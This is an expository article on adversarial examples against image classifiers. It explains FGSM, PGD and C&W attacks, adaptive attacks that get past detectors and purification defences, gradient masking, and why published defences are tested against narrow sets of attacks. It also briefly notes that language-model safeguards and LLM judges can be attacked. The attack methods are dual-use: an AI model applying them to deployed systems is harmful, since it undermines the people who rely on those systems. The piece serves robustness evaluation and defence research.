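# Why defences against adversarial images are tested on so few attacks, and what that does to claims of robustness

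## Attacks, defences and what a robustness score means

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "stop sign". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled pictures. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could make a network mislabel a picture it had classified correctly by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Such a picture is called an adversarial example, which is an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong while a person would still give it the original label. An attack is a procedure for making adversarial examples, and a defence is anything a designer adds or changes to stop attacks from working.

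The usual measure of a defence is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Researchers mostly compute it on a few public collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). Random testing would miss most of the problem, because an attacker searches directly for inputs that make the model fail. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, that a system that fails once in a billion random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of failing even once in a million trials.

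### Threat models

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker knows, wants and may change. Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody can test the claim fairly without one. For example, an attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label. Targeted attacks are harder in principle, so people who propose attacks tend to report targeted results and people who propose defences tend to report untargeted ones.

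The attack type and the perturbation budget define what the attacker may change. The attack type is a family of permitted changes, such as small pixel changes, warping or recolouring. The perturbation budget, written ε, caps the size of the change. Researchers nearly always measure the size of pixel changes with an Lp norm. If δ is the list of changes to all the pixel values, L∞ is the largest absolute change, L2 is the Euclidean length of δ, and L1 is the sum of the absolute changes. A fourth measure, L0, counts how many pixels changed. The most common budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in L∞. It allows every colour value, stored as a whole number from 0 to 255, to change by up to 8 at the same time.

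No Lp norm matches human perception well. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left barely changes how it looks but can produce a large L2 change. Carlini and colleagues call the Lp threat model "highly limited" but defend it, arguing that a model that fails against small pixel changes will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker too. However, robustness to small pixel changes does not imply robustness to a more realistic attacker.

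### Three attack algorithms

An attack algorithm is a procedure that searches for an adversarial example within an attack type. Let x be the image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The attacker wants to solve

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

subject to x + δ still being a valid image. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network in reasonable time. The three most used algorithms all approximate it with the gradient, which gives for each pixel value the direction and rate at which the loss changes.

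The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compute the gradient at the original image, keep only its signs, and move every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Their explanation for why so crude a method works is that many small changes add up. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. Moving each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by εmn. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at ε = 8/255 the score moves by about 96m, as much as switching 96 values with average weights from fully off to fully on. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. On MNIST, with a much larger ε of 0.25, FGSM made one undefended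 deep network misclassify 89.4% of the images.

For a purely linear two-class model FGSM finds the worst change exactly. A deep network is only roughly linear, and the gradient at the starting image can be a poor guide to what happens a distance ε away. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient at each. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the search begins at a random point inside the budget and then repeats

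$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, pulls back any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from the original. FGSM is the one-step case. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, the losses it reached clustered tightly, and they conjectured that no other method relying on gradients would do much better. The conjecture concerned the networks they examined, and it has much less force for a network whose designer has interfered with the gradients.

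The third algorithm, C&W, turns the problem round. It looks for the smallest change that works, where PGD looks for the most damage within a fixed size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, minimise

$$\|\delta\|_p + c\cdot f(x+\delta)$$

where f is positive as long as the model's score for the attacker's chosen label is below its score for some other label, and falls to zero when the chosen label comes out on top. The constant c sets the exchange rate between the two terms. If c is too small, the search keeps δ tiny and never changes the label; if it is too large, the search changes the label with a clumsier δ than necessary. So the algorithm runs a full search for one value of c, checks whether the label changed, adjusts c by binary search, and starts again. In their comparison of design choices, Carlini and Wagner used 20 values of c and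 10,000 gradient steps for each, against a single step for FGSM. They also tried seven versions of f and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. The worst was the loss that earlier work had mostly recommended.

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, call the two approaches fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks. A minimum-norm attack returns a distance for each image, so a single run estimates robust accuracy at every budget. This is useful because defences can rank differently at different budgets. When Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, changed the L2 budget on CIFAR-10 from the usual reference value, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking.

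### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or crafts images against a substitute model and hopes they also fool the target.

Adversarial images made to fool one model often fool another. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) trained digit classifiers on services run by Amazon and Google, then attacked them using only the labels they returned. They sent in a small set of digits, trained a substitute model on the returned labels, used the substitute to choose new inputs to send, and repeated the process. After 800 queries, they ran FGSM on the substitute. Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the resulting images and Google's 88.94%, though the perturbation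 budget was large, at 0.3.

Security engineers normally assume that the attacker knows how a protection works, because designs leak and keys are easier to replace than designs. The corresponding test for a defence is an adaptive attack, designed against that defence by someone who knows how it works. Running PGD with its default settings is not an adaptive attack, however well it works on ordinary networks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that even reusing an adaptive attack that beat an earlier defence is often not enough, because it may target a component that the new defence lacks.

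Adaptation matters most against gradient masking, in which a defence hides or distorts the gradients that attacks follow without removing the adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identifies three causes. An operation such as rounding may have no useful gradient, randomness inside the defence may make each computed gradient a noisy sample, or a long chain of computations may make the gradient vanishingly small or extremely large. In each case a gradient attack fails even though adversarial examples still exist, so the defence appears robust.

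Defensive distillation, an early and well-regarded defence, shows how misleading a robustness score can be. It involves training one network, then training a second to reproduce the first one's softened probabilities. This cut the success rate of the attacks of the time from 95% to 0.5%. Papernot and colleagues then found that FGSM failed when they ran it directly on the distilled network, but images they made by running it on an undistilled substitute fooled the distilled network. They hypothesised that distillation had flattened the gradients around the training images without removing the errors. Carlini and Wagner attacked distilled networks directly with their own algorithms and found an adversarial example for every image.

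### Three families of defence

*OTI* (2026), a paper on measuring how easily a given image can be attacked, lists adversarial training, input purification, detection and randomised smoothing, a certified method, among the main defence strategies.

Detection leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to identify and reject adversarial inputs. A current example is the detector in *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026). A fixed classifier names a class, and a second network, the verifier, reports how much probability it gives to that same class. If the probability is too low, the system rejects the image. Every detector wrongly rejects some clean images, and the designers set this one's threshold so that it rejects about 5% of them. The attacker must now fool the classifier and also get the verifier to give the wrong class enough probability to pass the threshold. An adaptive attack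 includes both goals in its loss. An attack aimed only at the classifier tests very little, because it doesn't try to get past the detector.

Input transformation cleans the image before classification. In the notation of Athalye and colleagues, a designer adds a preprocessing step g, such as a denoiser, to an existing classifier f and deploys f(g(x)), where g(x) stays close to x for normal images. The step g is meant to remove the attacker's small changes while keeping the pictured object recognisable. If g is smooth, the attacker can usually compute gradients straight through it. Many proposed versions of g are not smooth, or are random, which causes gradient masking. Researchers often test these defences by making adversarial examples for the bare classifier f and feeding them to the defended system. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating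 Against Weak Attacks*, object that a good result may mean only that the defended system has different weak points from the bare one.

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself, by training it on adversarial examples generated during training. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

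S is the set of permitted changes, and the expectation is the average over training images. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. In practice, each batch of images is altered by a few steps of PGD, the weights are updated to reduce the loss on the altered images, and the attack on the next batch uses the updated network. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM in 2014, and their MNIST network's error on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The designer has to choose S, and training doesn't include changes outside it. The method also depends on how well the attack approximates the inner maximum, and Tramèr and colleagues warn that a model trained against a weak attack will not resist a stronger one.

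### Why the score is an upper bound

True robust accuracy, for a given threat model, is the share of test images for which no permitted change causes an error. When an attack finds a permitted change that causes an error, anyone can confirm it by running the model on the altered image. If the attack finds none, either none exists or the search missed it. Robust accuracy measured with real attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. Certified robustness, a proof that no permitted change alters the prediction, gives a lower bound.

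Uesato and colleagues define a model's obscurity to an attack as the true worst-case loss minus the loss that the attack achieves. A model with high obscurity has many adversarial examples that this particular attack fails to find. They also point out that accuracy under attack systematically overstates robustness, whereas accuracy on clean test images is an unbiased estimate. A larger test set makes the clean estimate more precise, but only a better search for adversarial examples reduces the bias in the attack-based one.

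How well an attack searches can depend on the software that implements it. Cinà and colleagues scored attack implementations by how close each came to the best result that any of the tested attacks achieved. One refined version of PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. A researcher who picked the second library would have measured the same model as more robust. Evaluators now commonly run several algorithms together, most often AutoAttack, a fixed set of four. This helps, but the measured robustness can still be higher than the true robustness. A high robustness score may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and Scionis and colleagues note that evaluators can't tell which from AutoAttack alone.

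### Ten images and two attacks

When researchers test a defence against more than one attack, they have to combine the results, and how they do so makes a large difference to the robustness score. Suppose a model classifies ten unaltered test images correctly. Attack A fools it on images 1 to 4, and attack B fools it on images 4 to 8.

| Way of scoring | Images fooled | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
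| Attack A alone | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| Attack B alone | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 50% |
| Mean of A and B | – | 55% |
| Worst case for each image | 1 to 8 | 20% |

An attacker who has both algorithms will try both on each image and keep whichever works. Only images 9 and 10 survive both, so the defence scores 20% against this attacker. The mean is the expected score against an attacker who picks A or B at random and tries only that one. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to take the worst result for each image, then average over images.

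The separate scores do not determine the combined one. If every image that A fools were also among B's five, the combined score would be 50%. If the two sets had no image in common, it would be 10%. A reader who sees only the separate scores of 60% and 50% therefore knows only that the combined score is between 10% and 50%. Even the 20% is an upper bound, since a third attack might fool the model on image 9.

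Carlini and colleagues remark that in practice the strongest single attack often comes very close to the per-image worst case. That is plausible when several algorithms search the same small L∞ budget, because the best one tends to find most of the adversarial images the others find. It is less plausible when A changes pixels slightly and B rotates the picture. For such cases, Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define both the average of the error rates on each set of permitted perturbations and the error rate on the union of all the sets. With A and B as the two sets, the average would be 45% and the union error rate 80%. Tramèr and Boneh regard the union error rate, which corresponds to worst-case robustness over attacks, as the natural measure for security.

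### Two kinds of narrowness

An evaluation can be too narrow in two ways, and the word "attack" covers both. The evaluator may use too few attack algorithms, or poorly suited ones, within the stated threat model. Or the threat model may include too few attack types, so that even a perfect search would miss most of what a real attacker could do. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) makes nearly the same distinction mathematically. One error arises because the permitted set of images is smaller than the set of all images that keep their true label. The other arises because attacks maximise a proxy for misclassification.

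Maximising the loss can fail to find a misclassified image even with a perfect optimiser. Suppose a model with three classes gives the correct class a probability of 0.36 and the others 0.32 each. The model's answer is right, but the usual loss, which depends only on the correct class's probability, is high. At another permitted image the correct class gets 0.45 and a rival gets 0.50, so the answer is wrong even though the loss is lower. An attack that maximises the loss will return the first image and be counted as a failure, although the second would have succeeded.

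Results for the verifier of Vashagh and Razavi-Far illustrate both kinds. They took adversarial images that already fooled the classifier and counted how many also got past the verifier. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, three attack algorithms got 57.2%, 57.5% and 57.1% of their images through. A C&W-style attack in L2, with a budget of 3.0, got 95.6% through. The first three attacks are closely related. All are tuned to the same detector within the same budget, and one finishes with the same PGD refinement that another consists of. Their similar success rates are therefore modest evidence that the search was thorough, and they don't show how well the verifier resists L2 attacks.

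The jump to 95.6% also needs care, because a percentage for a new attack type means little without its budget. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image move by 8/255, the L2 length of the change is about 1.74. An L2 budget of 3.0, measured on the same pixel scale, therefore permits everything the L∞ budget does and a good deal more, so the comparison mixes a new attack type with a larger allowance. On STL-10, a collection of 96 by 96 pixel photographs, the same full L∞ change has an L2 length of about 5.2 at the original size, so neither budget contains the other. The L2 attack did worse there than the L∞ attacks, with 37.6% against about 51%.

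The two kinds of narrowness call for different evidence. To show that an evaluation used too weak a search, a critic must find adversarial examples within the designer's threat model that the designer's attacks missed. Finding them refutes the claim. Carlini and colleagues insist on this rule. If the designers claim robustness to L2 changes of at most 1.5, an L∞ attack that exceeds that limit is useful to know about but does not break the defence, because the claim did not cover larger changes. Showing that a threat model is too small requires attack types outside it that the designer neither trained nor tuned against. The original claim may survive that test and still be of little use to someone who has to run the system. Neither kind of evidence can replace the other. Testing a model with twenty L∞ algorithms does not show how it handles rotations, and a model that withstands a badly run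 rotation attack may fall to a competent one.

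## What defence papers test against, and why

Until 2018, designers of defences rarely tested their own work with an adaptive attack, meaning one made to break that particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues put the share who did at close to zero in 2017, one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The increase is large enough to be real, but the figures are rough because they come from three small groups of papers that attack specialists had picked for re-testing. The 2020 group was thirteen defences that had already passed review at three leading machine-learning conferences. *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020), an essay about that re-test, counts three of the thirteen with no adaptive attack, so "nearly all" means ten.

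An adaptive attack searches more thoroughly but does not widen the set of changes the attacker may make. All thirteen papers claimed robustness within some Lp norm. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, had already complained that most defences had been tested against only a small set of attacks under limited threat models. They give no count, but they list the intended threat model of each of the 16 models they compare. Two are undefended. Of the other 14, six are meant for L∞ changes, two for L2 changes, and six are labelled "general", meaning that the defence can serve under any threat model. None is listed under two norms. The benchmark they built in response has 15 attack algorithms, which was broad for 2019, but all of them work within L∞ or L2.

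For most published defences, the only test on record is probably the designers' own. In a footnote to their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues estimated that for every ten preprints proposing a defence, one paper sets out to re-test earlier defences. They don't explain how they counted, and a typical re-test covers about ten defences, so the ratio doesn't mean that nine in ten go unchecked. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues searched 612,495 preprints from ten years and found 1,652 that might propose a defence against adversarial examples. They also count just over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective. These two numbers can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because they deliberately let false positives through the filter and many of the 1,652 are small variations on adversarial training.

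### Seven defences from 2025 and 2026

The seven recent papers below cover the three families of defence. They are examples and can't show how common a practice is across the field, and a different seven might look somewhat better or worse.

Two of the seven defences are detectors, *VoteAlign* (2026) and the verifier of Vashagh and Razavi-Far. Two more, *MANI-Pure* (2025) and *NADD* (2026), are input transformations that clean the image with a diffusion model, a generative network that removes noise in many small steps. The other three modify adversarial training: *S2O* (2026), *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), and the method Wang, Mo and colleagues present in *Generalist++* (2025).

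APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. EOT (expectation over transformation) attacks randomised defences by averaging the gradient over several random draws. BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) handles a component with no useful gradient by replacing it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

| Paper | Attack algorithms | Permitted changes | Allowance for the defence |
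|---|---|---|---|
| *VoteAlign* | PGD (40 and 100 steps), two versions of APGD, AutoAttack | L∞ | Attacks aim at the classifier; the detector scores the results |
| Vashagh and Razavi-Far | PGD and two relatives, a C&W-style attack | L∞, L2 | Attacks aim at classifier and detector together |
| *MANI-Pure* | PGD, BPDA, AutoAttack | L∞, L2 | EOT with 10 draws per step |
| *NADD* | PGD, BPDA | Small pixel changes | EOT with 20 draws per step |
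| *S2O* | FGSM, PGD (20 steps), C&W (20 steps), AutoAttack | L∞ | Standard attacks on the trained network |
| *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* | FGSM, PGD (20 and 100 steps), C&W (30 steps), AutoAttack | L∞ | Standard attacks on the trained network |
| Wang and colleagues | PGD (20 steps), AutoAttack | L∞, L2 | Standard attacks on the trained network |

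Every attack in the table changes pixel values by small amounts. None warps, rotates or recolours the picture.

The lists of algorithms are also less varied than their length suggests. *VoteAlign* runs APGD on its own and again as part of AutoAttack, which contains two versions of it, and also runs plain PGD at two lengths. FGSM, 20-step PGD and 100-step PGD are much the same procedure run for different numbers of steps. Two of the papers run C&W for only 20 or 30 steps, a tiny fraction of the search that Carlini and Wagner used, so the same name can cover very different amounts of search. The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues advises against this kind of list and recommends a shorter table of attacks that differ from one another and that the evaluator has tuned to the defence.

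Training on one attack and testing on others is a partial remedy. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a detector only on PGD images, then tests it without retraining on images from C&W, AutoAttack and two other attacks, and reports that detection stays strong. It also tests the detector against an attacker who knows about it. But one of the two other attacks is FGSM repeated with momentum, and half of AutoAttack is APGD, so a good part of the "unseen" test images are closely related to the training images.

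Papers on detectors differ most in what they assume the attacker knows. *VoteAlign* assumes an attacker who optimises only for misclassification and ignores the detector. *USAD* (2026) also tests an attack that maximises the classifier's loss minus the detection statistic. Such a joint attack can defeat a detector almost completely. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained their verifier without adaptive examples, 99.8% of the images from a joint attack got past it, compared with 53.8% for the full version.

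Wang and colleagues test in two norms and report "union robustness", which is the mean of the two AutoAttack scores rather than the share of images that survive both attacks. For one version of their method, on the larger of two CIFAR-10 networks, the scores are 53.29% in L∞ and 68.07% in L2, and the reported union is 60.68%. Since the network classifies 88.10% of unaltered images correctly, the share that survives both attacks is between 33.3% and 53.29%. Wang and colleagues also test their networks on blurred, brightened and otherwise degraded pictures. These changes go beyond Lp norms, but no attacker searches for the worst blur, so the test is milder than an unforeseen attack would be.

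### Easy to define, easy to compare

Researchers have offered at least six explanations for this pattern, and the quality of the evidence varies widely. There are measurements of computing time and labour. The evidence for the appeal of a well-defined problem and of a shared benchmark consists of arguments and statements in the papers themselves. The evidence for default settings and incentives is mostly testimony, much of it from people who specialise in breaking defences.

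An L∞ limit takes one line to state, and an attack can enforce it by clipping pixel values. There is no formula for deciding whether a recoloured or warped picture still shows the same object. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓ_p Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, argue that nobody can formalise that kind of similarity. To test recolouring, a designer has to choose how to describe a change of colour, set a limit on it, and check with human viewers that the label still holds. Dong and colleagues acknowledge other threat models but prioritise the Lp ones as "well-defined and widely used".

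This explains the preference for Lp norms over warping or recolouring, but convention better explains why so many papers stop at L∞, since L2 is just as easy to define and nearly as easy to optimise. Two defences can share a ranking only if both have faced the same attack at the same budget, and researchers say openly that they choose settings for this reason. Wang and colleagues take their budgets from previous studies, and RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, fixes such settings for everyone. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) re-tested nine defences that adjust themselves to each incoming image. It used L∞ changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 because all nine papers had reported that setting, and it found the reported accuracy too high in every one.

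A defence can pass a fixed test without being secure, as Carlini (2018) shows with a toy cipher in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*. Suppose someone encrypts messages by shifting each letter 13 places, and a codebreaker shifts them back. If the designer changes the shift to 14, the old attack fails, but the cipher is no safer because the codebreaker only has to change one number. Similarly, a defence can defeat any fixed attack algorithm by disrupting some detail of how the algorithm works. Carlini estimated that well over half of the more than 200 defence preprints then in existence already withstood attackers limited to existing algorithms. On that view, one more defence that stops the standard attacks adds very little.

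Some designers use the common test even though they know it suits their defence badly. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion-based defences because it could not follow their gradients. The paper still uses a version of AutoAttack, one that computes the full gradient, so that readers can compare its results with those of adversarial training.

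*DIGN* (2026) shows how hard it can be to interpret a score on a shared test. It adds random noise and a smoothing filter to adversarially trained networks and reports 76.11% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, 29 points above a network of the same width without the additions. One of the gains in *S2O*, against 20-step PGD, is only 1.45 points. The 29-point gain could be a real advance, or the added noise could be masking the gradients.

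### Computing time and default settings

Computing time is the reason for testing so few attacks that has the most direct evidence, and diffusion-based defences show it best. To attack one, the attacker needs gradients through the whole cleaning process, which can take up to several hundred steps according to *NADD*. On CIFAR-10, *NADD* attacks each image with 200 steps of PGD and 20 random draws per step, or 4,000 gradient calculations. If cleaning takes 100 denoising steps, each image requires 400,000 forward and backward passes through the denoising network. On ImageNet, where the images are larger, *NADD* cuts the number of PGD steps from 200 to 20.

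*MANI-Pure* runs 10 steps with 10 draws on both datasets, or 100 gradient calculations per image, and gives "computational tractability" as the reason. Both papers call the attack PGD with EOT, but the other paper's version uses forty times as many gradient calculations on CIFAR-10. *MANI-Pure* also tests on only 512 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. At an accuracy of around 60%, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, in addition to any uncertainty about the strength of the attack.

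An actual attacker wouldn't face the same limit, because they may have only one image to alter, while an evaluator has thousands. Carlini and colleagues note in the 2019 guide that few realistic attackers could run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000.

Testing against more types of attack takes more computing. Talluri (2026), an independent researcher, points out in *AUTO-ART* that the number of runs grows with the number of attacks times the number of strengths tested. A benchmark with nine attacks at 20 strengths needs 180 runs for every model. Designers also have a reason to train on weak attacks, because training against a one-step attack takes about a tenth of the computing that multi-step methods need, according to *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026).

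However, computing demands do not explain everything in the table. An ordinary classifier needs little computation to attack, and *VoteAlign* includes five overlapping L∞ tests. Dropping one of them would have freed enough compute for an L2 test. The 2019 guide also recommends random rotations and shifts, which an evaluator can try by brute force without computing any gradients. For defences of this kind, habit seems to matter more than computing demands.

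Default settings are one likely source of such habits. Attack libraries let a designer run PGD or C&W in a few lines of code, with the step size and number of steps already filled in. The 2019 guide warns that attacks with these settings may fail against a new kind of defence. Software can also limit what people test. Dong and colleagues wrote their own platform in 2019 because the existing ones, including the popular CleverHans and Foolbox, could not support the full comparison they wanted.

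The evidence that defaults cause narrow testing is indirect. *S2O*, *DIGN*, Wang and colleagues and the activation-amplification paper all report PGD with 20 steps. The 2019 guide says that attacks at the usual budget may need 100 or even 1,000 steps to converge, and recommends doubling the number until the success rate stops rising. If researchers had run this check for each of the four papers, they would be unlikely to have settled on 20 independently every time. They more probably copied the number to make their results comparable, which again suggests that benchmarks are the explanation.

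Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) chose FGSM for *Evasion Attacks*, an educational study from Minot State University, because it is simple and widely used, and PGD because researchers commonly treat it as the stronger test. They then tested a basic defence, rounding each pixel to one of 16 levels, on PGD images they had already made for the undefended network. Accuracy rose from 32.47% to 46.56%. They present this as an illustration and warn against reading it as protection. A less careful paper could report the 14-point gain as robustness, even though the attack had not taken the rounding into account.

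### The labour of an adaptive attack

Outsiders must do much of the work of testing a defence before they can attack it. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested a set of defences in 2018, they spent five times as long re-implementing them as attacking them, according to a footnote in the 2019 guide. Published code only partly solves this problem. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues tried to run 211 diverse defences with public code and succeeded with 46. Most of the others did not work after a few hours, usually because of outdated software or missing instructions. Carlini and colleagues stress that this does not indicate errors in those papers.

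These figures help to explain why re-tests are rare, but not why the original tests are narrow, since designers have their own working code. Designers lack a general method for building attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences they tested, and concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Yet their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers and used only well-known tools. They call the problem methodological rather than technical. The effort goes into understanding what the defence does to the attacker's signal.

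Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, describe a case in which the final attack was almost trivial. The attacker here is a black-box one who sees the model's scores and keeps any small change that lowers the margin, which is the top score minus the runner-up. An earlier defence called AAA leaves the label alone but falsifies the margin. Its simplest version divides the range of margins into intervals of length τ, and in place of the true margin m it returns

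$$m' = 2\lfloor m/\tau \rfloor \tau + \tau - m$$

With τ = 4, a true margin that falls from 7 to 5 appears to rise from 5 to 7, so the attacker rejects a good step. A weakness emerged after feedback from reviewers, because the attacker can instead keep the steps that appear to raise the margin. AAA's designers then switched to a wavy curve with both rising and falling stretches, and claimed that it resisted adaptive attacks. Fu and colleagues had the attacker follow falling margins until progress stopped, then rising ones, then falling ones again. Accuracy under attack dropped from 61.7% to 41.5%. This change to the attack takes a few lines of code, but it required studying the curve first.

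AI agents might eventually do some of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* gave agents each defence's paper and code and asked them to produce adversarial examples. One agent broke 75% of a set of defences that experts had rewritten as clean teaching exercises, but only 13% of the defences in their original research code. For another agent, the figures were 54% and 21%. The gap suggests that untidy code is a large part of the difficulty, at least for an agent. These results date from March 2025, so they don't show what current agents can do.

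### Authors and reviewers

The argument about incentives comes largely from Carlini's 2020 essay. Someone who has spent six months building a defence has little reason to try hard to break it, because success would leave nothing to publish. Carlini does not accuse anyone of running a bad evaluation on purpose, but good attacks take time and nobody insists on them. In his 2018 recommendations, he describes a related problem, which is that papers often compare a new defence's score against fixed attacks with an older defence's score against adaptive ones. Fixed attacks are a weaker test, so the new defence scores higher and seems better.

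Reviewers could correct for this if enough of them knew how to judge an evaluation. Carlini reports that each of the three main machine-learning conferences was then receiving between 50 and 100 defence papers. With that many papers, even a small failure rate can let some bad ones through. To take an invented figure, if each paper had a 5% chance of getting no qualified reviewer, the chance of this happening to at least one of 50 papers would be 92%.

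Carlini complained most sharply that, as far as he could tell, the only way to get a defence accepted was to claim that it worked in all threat models, preferably with very high accuracy, while good papers with restricted claims kept being rejected. This would explain why papers make broad claims but run narrow tests, since a broad claim is easy to write but takes months to test. The six "general" defences in the list by Dong and colleagues fit this pattern.

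All of this comes from Carlini, one experienced attacker and reviewer. He gives no acceptance rates for broad and narrow claims, and outsiders can't work them out because rejected papers leave no public record. His point about scope may also be out of date, because some researchers now state the limits of their claims. *VoteAlign* and *S2O* specify an L∞ threat model. The defence by Fu and colleagues, accepted for a 2026 conference, covers only attackers who query the model's scores, and they say it neither helps nor harms against attackers who see only labels. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) restrict their claim in the same way in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*.

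### The case for a narrow test

None of these six reasons amounts to a defence of narrow testing, but there is a good one. It is the 2019 guide's argument for the Lp threat model, which can be put as a fact about sets. Let B(x) be all the images within the Lp budget around a picture x, and A(x) all the images that some realistic attacker could make from x. Then

$$B(x) \subseteq A(x) \text{ for every } x \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{robust accuracy over } A \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy over } B$$

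A model that fails the Lp test therefore also fails the realistic one, which is why Mangal and colleagues call Lp robustness a minimal requirement for using models where security matters. The requirement is precise, and anyone can check a claim that a defence has been broken, but models still fall short of it. Of the 15 training methods that Wang and colleagues compare on the larger CIFAR-10 network, the best produces a model that classifies 53% of images correctly under L∞ changes of 8/255.

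Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest version of this case in *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, by looking at what replaced the Lp problem. Much of the field now tries to stop language models from producing harmful text. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers often use another language model as the judge, and that judge makes mistakes and can itself be attacked. There is no natural limit on what the attacker may type. Text is discrete, which makes gradients much less useful, and people still find better attacks by hand than algorithms do. Many of the models are closed and change without notice, so researchers cannot repeat earlier experiments on them.

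A problem with a fixed budget and a clear measure of success looks valuable by comparison. Rando and colleagues call it a "toy" problem, partly as praise. They argue that if researchers cannot make progress on a carefully limited problem after a decade, there is little hope for the vaguer ones. They also present the opposing view, that the field left toy problems behind because it was finally ready to deal with the full complexity of real security. They answer that attacks on vague problems are worth publishing when the harm is clear and immediate, but that scientific understanding needs problems on which people can measure progress. They ask authors to say whether a paper is meant to show such harm or to advance scientific understanding.

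The argument requires B(x) to lie inside A(x), so the realistic attacker must be able to make every small pixel change. Someone who uploads an image file can do that, but someone who puts tape on a road sign cannot set individual pixel values in the camera's picture, so a model might fail the Lp test yet resist the tape. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that the Lp attacker is too strong in one respect and too weak in another, but still defend the threat model as a baseline.

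The inequality also gives only an upper bound, so a defence that scores 53% over B could score anything from 0 to 53% over A. Authors often write as if the score over B were a lower bound too. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* claims "optimal robustness across diverse adversarial attacks" for results that include PGD and BIM, an iterated form of FGSM. The 2019 guide uses those two as its example of nearly identical attacks, since they differ mainly in PGD's random starting point. Wang and colleagues describe their method as a promising step towards "fully robust classifiers" after testing two norms. Specialists may read such phrases as limited to the stated threat model, but a reviewer from another field, or an engineer choosing a model, has no reason to read them that way.

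Gains on the narrow test can come with losses elsewhere. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, beats MSD, which trains on several norms, by 49.8% to 46.7% under AutoAttack in L∞. In L2 it loses by 56.7% to 67.1%. A ranking based on L∞ alone would put TRADES first without showing that it trails by ten points in L2.

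## What theory says a limited set of attacks can show

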